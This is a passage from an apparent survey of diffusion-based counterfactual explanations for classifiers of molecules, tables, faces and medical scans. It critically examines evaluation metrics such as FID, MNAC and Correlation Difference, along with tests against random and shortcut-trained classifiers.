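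Bechtoldt and Bender show a real edit of this kind, in which a ring carbon becomes nitrogen while a different aromatic ring in the same molecule stays intact. They compared GDCE-I with earlier methods on this task and on Mutagenicity, a dataset of compounds labelled by whether they cause mutations in *Salmonella*. CF² can only delete bonds. XPlore can also add them, but neither it nor D4Explainer, a diffusion method, distinguishes types of bond. As in the tests of SCE, a flip counts as confirmed if a separately trained copy of the classifier also changes its prediction.

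| Dataset | Method | Flip rate | Confirmed flips | Confirmed flips that are valid molecules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mutagenicity | GDCE-I | 97.0% | 88.6% | 74.4% |
| Mutagenicity | XPlore | 92.2% | 58.6% | 5.0% |
| Mutagenicity | CF² | 62.2% | 51.0% | 50.8% |
| Mutagenicity | D4Explainer | 13.8% | 13.2% | 12.0% |
| Benzene | GDCE-I | 88.8% | 85.8% | 36.0% |
| Benzene | XPlore | 67.0% | 59.8% | 20.6% |
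| Benzene | CF² | 56.6% | 55.0% | 0.0% |
| Benzene | D4Explainer | 29.0% | 29.0% | 29.0% |

GDCE-I leads in every column, but nearly two thirds of its attempts on the benzene task fail to produce a valid molecule with a confirmed flip. One likely reason is that a ring carbon with a side group forms four bonds, while neutral nitrogen normally forms three. With a classifier that also uses bond types, 86.4 per cent of the valid counterfactuals had actually gained or lost a benzene ring. All of the failures were edits meant to add a ring, so the classifier had detected rings that were not there.

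In the Mutagenicity dataset, Bechtoldt and Bender studied molecules with a nitro group (NO₂) on a benzene ring, a well-known sign of a mutagen. The classifier classifies 94.6 per cent of these molecules as mutagenic. GDCE-I flipped 115 of 116 such predictions, and 93.0 per cent of the counterfactuals altered the feature. One moved the nitro group off the ring, and another replaced it with SO₂. This suggests that GDCE-I edits the relevant part of the molecule, but random edits of the same size would sometimes change the nitro group too. Across the dataset, the bonds added or removed amount to 34 per cent of the original number, and 11 per cent of the atoms change type.

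The origin of the edit is also uncertain, as with TIME, because the diffusion model learns from the classifier's labels and not from how the classifier produces them.

Exact inversion mattered less than one might expect. When Bechtoldt and Bender denoised with fresh random numbers instead, every prediction flipped, the copy's predictions matched 87.6 per cent of the flips, and slightly more of each molecule stayed the same. They describe a trade-off in which inversion makes smaller edits from the same noise level but needs a much higher level to flip the prediction (a median of step 51 instead of 11).

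### Tables

A row in a table usually mixes numbers with categories. For the numbers, Zhang, Barr and Paisley (2025), in *Tabular Diffusion Counterfactual Explanations*, use Gaussian noise and a guided step like DVCE's. For a column with K categories, the noise gradually makes all categories equally likely:

ᾱ_t · x_0 + (1 − ᾱ_t)/K

Loans in the Lending Club data run for either 36 or 60 months. When ᾱ_t has fallen to 0.5, a 36-month loan still appears as a 36-month loan with probability 0.75.

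Guidance is harder, because the classifier's gradient describes small changes and a loan term can only jump. One could run the classifier on every combination of categories, but ten columns with five categories each already have almost ten million combinations. The method, TDCE, instead replaces each category with a soft mixture, called a Gumbel-softmax vector. Its entry for category i is proportional to

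exp((g_i + log π_i)/τ)

where π_i is the category's probability, g_i is a Gumbel random number as in GDCE-I, and τ is a temperature. Suppose the two loan terms have probabilities of 0.75 and 0.25 and draw the random numbers 0.2 and 0.9. At τ = 1, the mixture is 60 per cent "36 months" and 40 per cent "60 months". At τ = 0.1, it is 98 per cent "36 months". The classifier can accept such a mixture and return a gradient, which TDCE multiplies by a weight and adds to log π_i. If this adds 1.5 to the entry for "60 months", that term's probability rises from 0.25 to 0.60. At the end, TDCE picks the category with the largest share.

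At a low temperature, the mixture is almost entirely one category, so the gradient can vanish or vary wildly, but at a high temperature TDCE's approximation becomes inaccurate. Zhang and colleagues start with a high temperature and lower it gradually, and they search for the best setting for each dataset.

Some columns must not change, such as an applicant's age. TDCE keeps them fixed much as RePaint preserves parts of a picture, by inserting a noisy copy of the original values at every step, and it restores the exact values at the end. The user still has to choose these columns carefully. If Alice's age is fixed, for example, the counterfactual leaves out the time she would need to earn the master's degree that would get her the loan.

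The comparison below covers two datasets, Lending Club and Adult, the second of which is used to predict whether someone's income is high. FACE looks for a suitable existing record, and CounterNet trains its own classifier together with a generator. Distance is calculated on the numerical columns. Category mismatch measures how much category frequencies differ from those in the target class.

| Method | Lending Club: flip rate | Distance | Category mismatch | Adult: flip rate | Distance | Category mismatch |
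|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wachter and colleagues' search | 60% | 0.34 | 0.12 | 57% | 0.27 | 0.13 |
| FACE | 85% | 0.69 | 0.06 | 75% | 0.89 | 0.06 |
| CounterNet | 99% | 0.35 | 0.15 | 94% | 0.86 | 0.09 |
| TDCE | 99% | 0.59 | 0.01 | 94% | 0.85 | 0.03 |

TDCE flips as many answers as any method here and reproduces the categories best. With one column fixed, it still flipped 99 per cent of the answers on Lending Club and 86 per cent on Adult. It takes 0.3 seconds for 100 loan applicants, compared with 0.9 for Wachter and colleagues' search. However, the study's four datasets have only one to three categorical columns each, so they hardly test how TDCE handles large numbers of category combinations.

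The low mismatch is also a doubtful advantage for an explanation. Zhang and colleagues found that the Lending Club classifier relies mainly on the applicant's credit score and less on the loan term. The other methods tend to leave the loan term unchanged, while TDCE changes it so that the counterfactuals have the same mix of terms as the target class. Zhang and colleagues count this in TDCE's favour because the results are more realistic. But the extra change doesn't look suspicious in a table, and it can mislead an applicant just as the changed gender does in Freiesleben's example.

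### Predicted numbers

A model that predicts a number has no decision boundary, so the user has to choose a target value. Ha and Bender (2025), in *Diffusion Counterfactuals for Image Regressors*, call it the reference value and minimise

(r(x′) − ỹ)²

where r is the model and ỹ the reference value. They stop when the prediction is within 0.05 of the target, on a scale from 0 to 1. For a model that estimates age from CelebA-HQ portraits, they set the target to 80 years for young faces and to 10 for old ones.

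Ha and Bender tried two ways of making the edit. AC-RE adapts ACE and changes pixels. They had to drop ACE's penalty on distance from the original because the penalty kept the predicted age from changing. Diff-AE-RE changes the short code of a diffusion autoencoder, the kind of generator used for the global directions, and includes a small penalty on changes to the code. The earlier *Counterfactual Explanations for Medical Image Classification and Regression using Diffusion Autoencoder* (Atad, Schinz and colleagues, 2024) also edits such codes, but its regressor takes the codes as input, while Diff-AE-RE can explain a separate model that takes pixels as input.

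| Method | Disagreement with a second model | FID | Same person, by face recognition | Attributes changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AC-RE (pixels) | 0.260 | 30.9 | 93.1% | 2.68 |
| Diff-AE-RE (codes) | 0.184 | 26.7 | 80.1% | 3.61 |

The first column, which replaces the flip rate, gives the average difference between the ages that the model under study and a second, separately trained model predict for the counterfactual. For AC-RE, this difference is about a quarter of the scale and roughly five times the models' usual error. Much of the apparent ageing must therefore depend on peculiarities of one network. The difference is smaller for Diff-AE-RE, but it also changes more of the face.

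Both FIDs are far above the 1.45 that ACE achieved for changing a face from "young" to "old". Ha and Bender point out that a classifier's prediction flips at the boundary, whereas here the face has to change all the way to the target age. FID also compares the results with the original portraits, so even perfect pictures of the same people at 80 would have a high FID.

Editing towards several target values can show whether a model relies on different features across its range, which a class label cannot show. Ha and Bender edited an image of one person, whose age the model predicted as 20, towards ages 10, 40, 60 and 80. With Diff-AE-RE, the main change towards 40 was a new earring. Towards 60, the jaw and neck changed shape, the hair thinned and wrinkles appeared. At 80, the lips and eyebrows were thinner as well. The model may therefore rely on different features at different ages.

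Diff-AE-RE also often added glasses to make young people look older. Ha and Bender checked this with a separate image editor, as Schrodi and colleagues did for LDCE. Adding glasses raised the predicted age by seven years on average and by eleven in one case, so the model responds to them. They did not test the earring this way, so the autoencoder may have added it because older people in its training pictures wear more jewellery.

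### Medical scans

Medical images are still grids of pixels, but they may need a much larger edit than closing a mouth. *Diffusion-based Iterative Counterfactual Explanations for Fetal Ultrasound Image Quality Assessment* (Pegios, Lin and colleagues, 2024) explains a classifier that decides whether an ultrasound scan of a fetal head is good enough for measurement. A good scan cuts through the head in a standard plane, which shows certain structures, such as the thalamus, and leaves out others. Correcting a scan taken from the wrong angle means changing the whole picture, so a mask or a penalty on changed pixels would prevent it.

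Diff-ICE runs FastDiME without a mask five times in a row. Each round adds noise to the previous result and guides it further towards "standard plane", while a perceptual loss penalises differences from the original scan. Doing everything in one round worked badly because very strong guidance produced adversarial examples and a higher noise level changed the anatomy of the head. After one round, 98.2 per cent of predictions had flipped, the same share as after five. Going from one round to five increased the average gain in an oracle model's quality score from 0.253 to 0.371, but reduced similarity to the original from 0.856 to 0.790. The five rounds took 5.3 hours for 423 scans, compared with 37.7 hours for DiME.

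One consultant in fetal medicine, with ten years' experience in obstetric imaging, also compared 50 real scans with their counterfactuals, without being told which were real, and preferred the counterfactual 41 times. Pegios and colleagues had drawn the pairs only from cases in which the oracle already rated the counterfactual as an improvement, so the result does not apply to all of the scans. The comparison also measures only image quality. If the original scan missed the thalamus, the generator had to invent it, and no expert can tell from the picture whether this fetus's thalamus looks like that. This matters for one of the uses that Pegios and colleagues suggest, predicting outcomes for patients whose scans are poor. As an explanation, the picture can still show a trainee which features lead the classifier to rate a scan more highly.

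In *DeCoDEx*, Fathi, Kumar and colleagues (2024) worked with chest X-rays, some of which showed pleural effusion, a build-up of fluid around the lungs. In one experiment, they drew a black dot in the centre of 90 per cent of the X-rays with an effusion and 10 per cent of the healthy ones. The classifier learned to detect the dot instead of the disease. It correctly classified only 2.2 per cent of the X-rays with an effusion but no dot, and 8 per cent of the healthy X-rays with a dot. A second dataset used real support devices, such as tubes and pacemakers, in place of the dot.

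DeCoDEx adds a detector for the confounding object to guidance like DiME's:

L = λ_c · L_class + λ_d · L_det + λ_p · L_perc

The first and last terms are the class loss and the perceptual distance, as before. The middle term penalises any change in the detector's output, so its gradient opposes the classifier's wherever the classifier's gradient would add or remove the object.

| Dataset | Version | Flip rate | Detector's answer unchanged |
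|---|---|---|---|
| Dot | Without detector | 89.8% | 25.8% |
| Dot | With detector | 100% | 97.8% |
| Support devices | Without detector | 97% | 76.3% |
| Support devices | With detector | 89% | 99% |

Without the detector, the counterfactuals of healthy patients gained dots. With the detector, the dots stayed as they were and the edges of the lungs changed instead. Fathi and colleagues call this accurate explainability, but the images with added dots are the accurate explanation of this classifier, because the detector keeps the counterfactuals from changing the feature that the classifier mainly uses.

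The flip rate of 100 per cent is suspicious for the same reason. If DeCoDEx removes an effusion and keeps the dot, the result should resemble a real healthy X-ray with a dot, and the classifier labels 92 per cent of those as diseased. The edited images must therefore contain something else that changes the classification, perhaps an adversarial pattern or a change to the dot too faint for the detector to register. Fathi and colleagues do report small changes throughout their images.

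No clinician took part in this assessment. Fathi and colleagues relied on automatic scores and their own comparison of the edits with the known signs of an effusion. They also retrained the classifier with 200 of the counterfactuals added to the training data. It then recognised 53.1 per cent of healthy X-rays with a dot, up from 8 per cent, but only 12.1 per cent of effusions without a dot. With real devices, accuracy in the corresponding groups rose by about one percentage point. The counterfactuals evidently contain some information about the disease, which makes them more useful for repairing the classifier than for explaining it.

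*Explaining 3D Computed Tomography Classifiers with Counterfactuals* (2025) notes that generating whole three-dimensional scans takes a great deal of memory and that training data are scarce. It uses a two-dimensional autoencoder, applied slice by slice, rather than a diffusion model. *DreaMR* (2023) uses diffusion for functional MRI, which records brain activity over time. To save computation, it divides the noise levels into a few ranges and computes the classifier's gradient on a fully denoised sample once per range, whereas DiME does so at every step.

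### Realism without a viewer

Few people can tell whether a row of credit data or a radar signal is realistic, whereas anyone can see that a face with two noses is not. Software can check whether a molecule obeys the rules of bonding, but this is only a minimum requirement, because many properties of a drug depend on its three-dimensional shape, which Bechtoldt and Bender note is missing from the graph. They also tested GDCE-I on tweets, which their dataset represents as graphs of words that occur together. It flipped 99.6 per cent of the sentiment predictions but replaced about half of the words, and there is no comparable rule for checking whether the result still makes sense.

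For tables, *CEL* (Furman, Lenkiewicz and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 14 methods, none of them diffusion models, measures realism as likelihood. It trains a normalizing flow on the records that the classifier assigns to each class, then computes the counterfactual's likelihood under that flow. This uses one generator to evaluate another, and it can favour a method that optimises a similar quantity, as one of the 14 does. A counterfactual can also be typical of the target class but impossible for a particular applicant, for example if it requires them to become ten years younger.

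Nearest neighbours give a more concrete standard of realism. *Towards plausibility in time series counterfactual explanations* (Kostrzewa, Galus and Zięba, 2026) uses the classifier's gradient, without a diffusion model, and pulls the signal towards the most similar real signals of the target class. Its distance measure allows for stretching in time, so a heartbeat that comes slightly late still counts as similar. But a possible signal that nobody has recorded would count as unrealistic.

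Seifi, Ibrahimi and colleagues (2025) use an autoencoder in *GenFacts* and include a study with human participants in their assessment. They edit radar recordings of gestures and the pen movements of handwritten letters, which they chose as an intuitive benchmark. Anyone who can read can judge whether a pen movement still forms a letter, but a method that draws good letters may produce radar signals that no hand could cause.

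## How the methods score, and what the scores miss

Several research groups have tested their methods on the same task, reversing a classifier's "smile" prediction for CelebA-HQ portraits, so one can put their scores side by side. *FiRe* includes such a comparison:

| Method | FID | Attributes changed (MNAC) | Correlation Difference | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiME | 18.10 | 2.63 | 1.82 | 97.0% |
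| TIME | 10.98 | 2.97 | 2.32 | 97.1% |
| ACE | 3.21 | 1.56 | 2.61 | 95.0% |
| RCSB | 3.04 | 1.22 | 3.22 | 98.9% |
| MaskDiME | 2.51 | 1.41 | 2.67 | 99.4% |
| FiRe | 1.98 | 1.22 | 2.58 | 99.9% |

Lower is better in every column except the flip rate. The FID falls by 89 per cent from DiME to FiRe. DiME and TIME have the worst FIDs but the best Correlation Differences, which measure how well the edits reproduce the correlations between attributes in the data. The text-prompted version of LDCE has an even better Correlation Difference (1.68), with an FID of 13.6.

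Some of these figures are less reliable than they look. ACE's flip rate of 95.0 per cent is probably a lower bound, since Jeanneret and colleagues state only that at least 95 per cent of their attempts succeeded. They also found that DiME, with its original settings, flipped just 41 per cent of the answers on CelebA-HQ, so they strengthened its guidance. Stronger guidance had worsened DiME's FID on the smaller CelebA pictures, and it may account for part of DiME's FID of 18.10 here. FiRe, by contrast, uses the noise level and number of rounds that gave it the best results on this task. Stefanowski (2026), in *Challenges in Evaluating Explanation Methods for Static and Evolving Data*, describes a similar pattern across the field, in which papers that introduce a counterfactual method generally show that it beats earlier ones on selected measures, and many methods optimise such measures directly.

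### Flip rate and closeness

The flip rates are all so high that they hardly separate the methods. A method can also reach a high flip rate without explaining anything, because every successful adversarial example counts as a flip. In *On Quantitative Evaluations of Counterfactuals*, Hvilshøj, Iosifidis and Assent (2021) ran Wachter and colleagues' gradient search, which has no generator, on a CelebA-HQ make-up classifier. The search flipped 96.1 per cent of the classifier's answers, about as many as the diffusion methods in the table flip for "smile".

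Adding a measure of closeness doesn't help. On a sum of two pixel distances, the gradient search scored 147, while a method with a generative model scored 684. Hvilshøj and colleagues also show two attempts to turn a handwritten 7 into a 9, and the one that still looks like a 7 is about ten times closer to the original than the one that looks like a 9. *Diffusion-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations* (2023) says pixel distances are of little use for judging such pictures and recommends LPIPS instead. LPIPS agrees better with what people see, so it would also be low for a change that nobody can see.

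Failed attempts can distort the other scores too. Following earlier studies, Jeanneret and colleagues calculate FID and MNAC only from counterfactuals that flip the answer, so if a method fails on the difficult faces, its scores cover only the easy ones. The effect is small when 97 per cent of attempts succeed, but it could be large for ACE's edits between zebras and sorrel horses, where the flip rate was as low as 47 per cent.

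### What a low FID can mean

If every counterfactual were identical to its original, the two sets of images would have the same mean and covariance, and the FID would be zero. Farid and colleagues therefore describe FID as strongly biased towards methods that barely alter the pixels. The usual remedy is the split FID, which Jeanneret and colleagues introduced with ACE. It compares the counterfactuals of one set of photographs with the originals from another.

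On this score, FiRe improves on DiME by 35 per cent (17.9 against 27.7) instead of 89. The ranking of two methods can also change. On the "age" task, a version of ACE that penalises Euclidean distance has a better FID than DiME (16.4 against 18.7) but a slightly worse split FID (28.2 against 27.8).

Splitting the photographs in half prevents a method from gaining an advantage when a picture is compared with its own copy. But if a method returned every photograph unchanged, its output would still be real photographs. Its score would be the distance between two random halves of the collection, which is probably lower than any score in the comparison.

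The cross-over scheme that Augustin and colleagues devised for DVCE closes this loophole by comparing the edits with real photographs from the group of classes that contains the targets, so an unchanged image scores poorly. For smiles, the equivalent would be to compare faces edited to look serious with real photographs of serious faces.

Even then, FID doesn't compare each counterfactual with its own original. Hvilshøj and colleagues point out that a good generator could score well by producing realistic pictures unrelated to the input. A program that replaced every photograph of a smiling woman with one of a serious stranger would have an excellent FID under either scheme and a high flip rate, so only a measure of how close each counterfactual is to its original would reveal the failure.

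FID also depends on the network that supplies the features, and Hvilshøj and colleagues used a small classifier instead of the standard image network. For one set of altered digits, the FID was 50.2 with pixel values between −0.5 and 0.5, and 24.9 with values between 0 and 1 and a network retrained for that range. On digits, the gradient search had a better FID than the generative method (50.2 against 90.7), although its results looked less like the target digits. On faces, the generative method had the better FID, as it should (98.4 against 205.6). *Diffusion-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations* recommends including FID because it was the only measure of realism on its list, which is a weak reason to trust it. Participants in DVCE's user study gave the highest realism ratings to the method with the worst FID.

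### Counting changed attributes

Researchers usually count a low MNAC as good, but Jeanneret and colleagues object to this in the DiME paper. Suppose a classifier relies on several features that accompany smiles. One explanation method changes all of them, while another changes only the mouth. The second gets the better MNAC because it leaves out the other features the classifier uses.

This may be happening in the comparison above. Jeanneret and colleagues used photographs of real people to show that the CelebA-HQ smile classifier also responds to high cheekbones, which is one of the labelled attributes. Their definition of MNAC counts the smile itself as one change. If *FiRe* counts the same way, a score of 1.22 leaves about 0.22 other changes per face, so the oracle registered a change in the cheekbones for at most about one face in five. Changes too slight for the oracle to register would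 not affect the count. Still, the best scores in this column may belong to methods that rarely show a feature the classifier is known to use.

Hvilshøj and colleagues' Label Variation Score measures each attribute separately. They train a classifier for each one and measure how much its predicted probabilities change between the original and the counterfactual, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a standard distance between probability distributions. A person then decides which changes are acceptable. If an edit adds make-up, a change in "lipstick" is expected but a change in "smiling" is not. This gives more information than a single count, but the classifiers were trained on the same photographs. If one of them partly detects lipstick from the rest of the make-up, it may register lipstick that isn't there. Jeanneret and colleagues doubt both measures because so many attributes in CelebA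 are correlated.

### Correlation Difference

Their own proposal, the Correlation Difference, compares two sets of correlations. Let O_a(x) be 1 if the oracle sees attribute a in picture x and 0 if it doesn't, and let M(x) be the counterfactual. The change in the attribute is

δ_a(x) = O_a(M(x)) − O_a(x)

which is 1 if the attribute appears, −1 if it disappears and 0 if it stays the same. Now let c_a be the correlation between attribute a and smiling in the labels of the dataset, and c′_a the correlation between δ_a and the change in the smile, taken over all successful counterfactuals. Then

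CD = Σ_a |c_a − c′_a|

Suppose the correlation between earrings and smiles is 0.2, and half of 100 counterfactuals add a smile while the other half remove one. If no earrings change, earrings contribute 0.2 to the sum. If earrings appear with two of the added smiles and disappear with two of the removed smiles, c′_a is √(4/100), or 0.2, and the contribution is zero. If they change in this way on half of the faces, c′_a is 0.71 and the contribution rises to 0.51. The score therefore worsens when a method changes either too few accompanying features or too many.

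A method that changed only the smile would have a perfect MNAC, but its Correlation Difference would be the sum of the absolute values of all the other correlations. This helps explain why RCSB ties for the best MNAC in the table but has the worst Correlation Difference.

Jeanneret and colleagues used the new score, Correlation Difference, to re-examine their own results on CelebA. DiME had changed 3.72 attributes on average (its MNAC score), 20 per cent fewer than the 4.63 changed by DiVE with 100 optimisation steps. But DiME's Correlation Difference was 2.30 and DiVE's was 2.36, a gap of less than 3 per cent. The researchers conclude that the MNAC results had given a misleading impression of DiME's superiority.

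However, the score has its own problem, because c_a comes from the photographs' labels, not from the classifier under study. If one smile classifier uses earrings and another uses only the mouth, the standard is the same for both, so a method that correctly left the earrings alone for the second classifier would lose points. A classifier can also learn a stronger or weaker link than the one in the labels, or rely on something unlabeled, such as a hospital tag on an X-ray.

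Calculating c_a from the classifier's predictions instead would not solve the problem. If people who wear earrings smile more often, even a classifier that uses only the mouth will predict "smiling" more often for them. Earrings would then correlate with the predictions without influencing any of them.

An ablation of ACE shows that the generator alone can improve the Correlation Difference. Before ACE's final inpainting stage, its edits for "smile" on CelebA had a Correlation Difference of 3.05 and changed 3.48 attributes. Jeanneret and colleagues then added noise to these pictures and denoised them again without guidance from the classifier. The Correlation Difference fell by nearly half, to 1.68, while the number of changed attributes stayed almost the same (3.43). They take this as evidence that the generative model captures the dependencies between attributes. The generator's effect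 on the score may also partly explain the good results of DiME, TIME and LDCE, which let the generator redraw more of the picture than the masked methods do.

### How quickly the answer changes

*Cycle-Consistent Counterfactuals by Latent Transformations* (Khorram and Li, 2022) introduced the Counterfactual Transition metric, COUT, which uses the classifier under study. COUT tracks the classifier's probabilities for the original and target classes as the edit is gradually copied into the original image. The score is high if the target class becomes more probable and the original class less probable after only a few pixels are copied. It can be negative if the original class remains more probable than the target for most of the process, as in ACE's edits between zebras and sorrels (−0.45 for the version with the lowest flip rate).

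An adversarial attack that changed a few pixels strongly enough would score very well on COUT, regardless of how the picture looked. COUT also relies on outputs for half-copied pictures, which are unrealistic, so these outputs may have little relation to the classifier's outputs for photographs.

Pushing an edit further than necessary can also raise COUT. *FiRe* attributes its modest COUT of 0.62 to stopping at the first sufficient counterfactual. In its ablation, the version with the highest COUT (0.88) edited at a fixed noise level without a mask, and its FID was 19.13.

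Stefanowski observes that, beyond checking validity, there are no clear guidelines for choosing among such measures, and that some of them contradict one another. To select among several counterfactuals for the same input, he and his colleagues first discard any that another counterfactual equals or beats on every measure. If too many remain, a second step picks one. Applying the first step to the six methods, with the four scores in the table, eliminates ACE, RCSB and MaskDiME, because FiRe equals or beats each of them on every score. FiRe, TIME and DiME remain. If COUT is added, on which RCSB scores 0.83 and MaskDiME 0.69, only ACE is eliminated. Any claim that one method is the best therefore depends heavily on the choice of scores.

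### What people think of the explanations

In *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?*, Liedeker, Ell and colleagues (2026) tested whether the scores agree with people's judgement. The study had 167 participants and covered 85 counterfactuals, all produced by one method that doesn't use diffusion. The data were tables on mushroom edibility, obesity levels and heart disease. Participants saw the original and the counterfactual in a table with the changed entries highlighted. They rated the accuracy of the prediction and the explanation's clarity, plausibility, level of detail and overall quality on a four-point scale. Each explanation received about 24 sets of ratings.

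Liedeker and colleagues compared the average ratings with seven automatic measures, including the number of changed features, the distance from the original, the distance from the training data and an oracle score. Across all 85 explanations, only the trust score correlated significantly with the combined rating. The trust score divides the counterfactual's distance from the nearest other class by its distance from the class the model predicts for it. Its correlation was 0.31, which accounts for about 9 per cent of the variation in the ratings. The correlations for the other measures were all between −0.1 and 0.1.

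The results also differed between the datasets. For mushrooms, several measures of how much had changed correlated negatively with the ratings (−0.38 to −0.64). For obesity, the correlations were mostly positive, and for heart disease there was no clear pattern. Liedeker and colleagues infer that people preferred small changes for mushrooms and more comprehensive ones for obesity. But their scale ran from 1 ("definitely yes") to 4 ("definitely no"), and they don't say whether they reversed it before calculating the correlations. If they didn't, the correlations would imply the opposite preferences. Either way, the diversity of the changed features went with better ratings in one of these two datasets and worse ratings in the other.

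Combining the measures did not help much. Liedeker and colleagues tried all 127 possible combinations with five kinds of predictive model. Even the best, random forests, did worse on average than guessing the mean rating every time. However, the study was small, and within a single dataset it could reliably detect only correlations of 0.5 or more. Participants also agreed poorly with one another, which limits how closely any measure could match their ratings.

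These results only partly carry over to diffusion edits. The number of changed features resembles MNAC, and the distance from the original resembles a pixel distance, but the study did not test FID, LPIPS, the Correlation Difference or COUT. Someone looking at an edited face also has to find the changes without highlighting, and can see at once if an eye is in the wrong place. The study is still a good reason to check whether an image score matches viewers' judgments before assuming it does. For FID, DVCE's user study is more direct evidence, though it was also small.

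People's ratings are more consistent with each other. In *Predicting Satisfaction of Counterfactual Explanations from Human Ratings of Explanatory Qualities*, Domnich, Veski and colleagues (2025) analysed 206 people's ratings of 30 counterfactuals, again for tabular data. The best predictors of satisfaction were feasibility, meaning that one could act on the suggested changes, and trust that the changes would have the promised effect. The other ratings alone still explained 58 per cent of the variation in satisfaction. Feasibility makes sense for a loan applicant, but its meaning is unclear for an X-ray or the shape of a person's cheekbones. Rating patterns also differed with medical background and experience of machine learning, so lay people's opinions may be a poor guide to what a radiologist needs.

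A viewer's satisfaction with an explanation does not show that the explanation is faithful to the classifier. Viewers can judge whether an edited face looks real, but not whether the classifier used every feature that changed, and they may well be most satisfied with an explanation that confirms what they already believed.

*Interactivity x Explainability* (2025) studied how people use counterfactuals when they can choose the edits themselves. Participants could explore 64 edited versions of a bird photograph and see how the model's prediction and its explanation changed. Twelve found this overwhelming. But of the sixteen participants who had been confused by a concept-based explanation, six used the edited images to test their interpretation and reached a more accurate one.

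## Tests against classifiers whose habits are known

Several valid counterfactuals for the same input can look entirely different, and the pictures alone don't show which is most faithful to the classifier. *Faithful Model Explanations through Energy-Constrained Conformal Counterfactuals* (2023) illustrates this with three methods that turn a handwritten 9 into a 7 for one classifier. Wachter and colleagues' search returns a picture almost identical to the original. A second method returns something like an adversarial example, and a third, which uses a generative model, returns a believable 7. The third picture looks best, but it depends on the generative model as well as the classifier.

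Researchers can judge these counterfactual images only if they know in advance what the classifier responds to. They have therefore tested the methods on a network with random weights, which has learned nothing, and on classifiers they trained to use a planted shortcut.

### Oracles and a network with random weights

For *Diffusion-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations*, Väth, Frühwald and colleagues took 300 ImageNet photographs, 50 from each of six classes, including cheetah, mashed potato and coral reef. They used their own version of DVCE to edit each photograph towards each of 11 target classes. They repeated this for seven classifiers, with and without the cone projection (which mixes in a robust classifier's gradient) and with and without the clean-image estimate, for a total of 300 · 11 · 7 · 4 = 92,400 edits.

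One of the seven classifiers was an AlexNet, an early image network, with random weights. Another was the robust ResNet-50 that also served as the helper in the cone projection. For each edit, Väth and colleagues checked whether other classifiers, acting as oracles, also assigned the picture to the target class. The main results cover only target classes similar to the original, such as leopard for a cheetah. The ranges in the table run from the least to the most favourable trained oracle:

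| Classifier under study | Flip rate | Target class according to oracles | Flip rate without cone projection | Target class according to oracles, without cone projection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust ResNet-50 | 84% | 66–76% | 84% | 65–76% |
| AlexNet | 99% | 32–43% | 98% | 3–10% |
| U-Net encoder | 99% | 36–57% | 95% | 5–30% |
| ConvNeXt | 95% | 28–54% | 83% | 1–20% |
| Swin transformer | 90% | 30–64% | 71% | 1–28% |
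| SimCLR | 45% | 7–20% | 57% | 1–3% |
| AlexNet with random weights | 0% | 14–23% | 0% | 0–4% |

For AlexNet, the U-Net encoder, ConvNeXt and Swin, between 90 and 99 per cent of the edits flipped the classifier's prediction, but most oracles classified fewer than half of the edited pictures as the target class. Some of this disagreement comes from the oracles' own errors. The robust ResNet-50 classifies only 57.9 per cent of real ImageNet photographs correctly and AlexNet 63.3 per cent, so both would misclassify many perfect pictures of the target class. ConvNeXt and Swin, which classify more than 87 per cent correctly, assigned 38 to 64 per cent of the edits for the same four classifiers to the target class, still far below the flip rates.

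Removing the cone projection lowers the oracle scores of these four classifiers by 26 to 39 percentage points, while the flip rates fall much less. Without the helper, 83 per cent of the edits still flip ConvNeXt's prediction, but Swin detects the target class in only 20 per cent of them, down from 54 per cent. The oracles' recognition of the target class therefore depended mostly on the helper.

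The random network gives the clearest evidence of this. As expected, none of its edits were valid, and its gradient contains no information about leopards or anything else. The diffusion model had no class labels either. Yet the oracles detected the target class in 14 to 23 per cent of the pictures, and in almost none without the cone projection, so the class features came from the helper. A user who saw only these pictures could easily have concluded that the random network had learned what a leopard looks like.

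Väth and colleagues recommend discarding every edit that fails to flip the classifier under study, which would remove all of the random network's pictures. It would not remove edits where a faint pattern flips a trained classifier's prediction while the helper produces the visible features. The random network gives a rough idea of how large this problem might be. With ConvNeXt as the oracle, 17 per cent of the random network's edits show the target class, compared with 38 to 64 per cent for AlexNet, the U-Net encoder and Swin. The trained classifiers seem to contribute a good deal, but subtracting 17 per cent would not measure their contribution, because a trained classifier's gradient may point partly in the same direction as the helper's.

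The low oracle scores could mean that the method failed, producing adversarial examples instead of counterfactuals. They could also mean that it worked and exposed the classifiers' reliance on features that have little to do with the class. Väth and colleagues give both readings but warn against holding the scores against the method. They argue that an explanation should help users decide how far to trust a classifier, and that these edits give users a reason to trust it less.

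The robust ResNet-50's high scores fit either reading. It may rely on more meaningful features, or its gradient may be easier for DVCE to follow. But the cone projection ablation shows that the oracle score does not depend on the classifier alone. Both runs used the same ConvNeXt network, photographs and target classes, yet Swin's agreement fell from 54 to 20 per cent. Even if the second reading is right, a change that nobody can interpret shows only that the classifier has some weakness. A user who wants to fix it needs to know which feature is responsible.

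The other ablation gave the classifiers the noisy image instead of DVCE's clean-image estimate. Among classifiers not trained on noisy images, the flip rate fell from 95 to 37 per cent for ConvNeXt, from 90 to 35 for Swin and from 45 to zero for SimCLR. It stayed the same for the U-Net encoder and the robust ResNet-50, which were both trained on noisy images. AlexNet's rate fell by only 8 percentage points, and Väth and colleagues suspect that such a small network learns few features and is therefore less sensitive to noise.

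Unlike the other classifiers, SimCLR learned its features without class labels, and its flip rate varied widely between the six original classes. It is also the only classifier whose answers flipped more often without the cone projection. Väth and colleagues suggest that its gradient and the helper's often point in different directions, so a compromise between them isn't useful.

Results were worse when the target class was unlike the original. For edits such as turning a cheetah into a burrito, AlexNet still assigned the target class to 96 per cent of the pictures, but the trained oracles did so for only 18 to 22 per cent. Perhaps no small change can make a photograph of a cheetah show a burrito, in which case a valid counterfactual for such a pair is almost certain to be adversarial.

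### Planted shortcuts

Planting a shortcut in the training data makes it easier to tell a failed explanation from a flawed classifier, because the flaw is known. Bender and colleagues used this approach to test SCE, the method that searches with a smoothed copy of the classifier. They pasted a copyright tag into the bottom right corner of CelebA photographs so that it correlated with smiling, then trained a classifier on the result. A faithful set of counterfactuals for this classifier should include changes to the tag.

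They also used the artificial images of squares, where the classifier relies on the background. Another test used Camelyon17, a collection of microscope images of tissue with and without breast cancer metastases. They chose images so that the malignant tissue came from one hospital and the benign tissue from another. The two hospitals' images differ in colour, which a network can learn more easily than the appearance of cancer cells.

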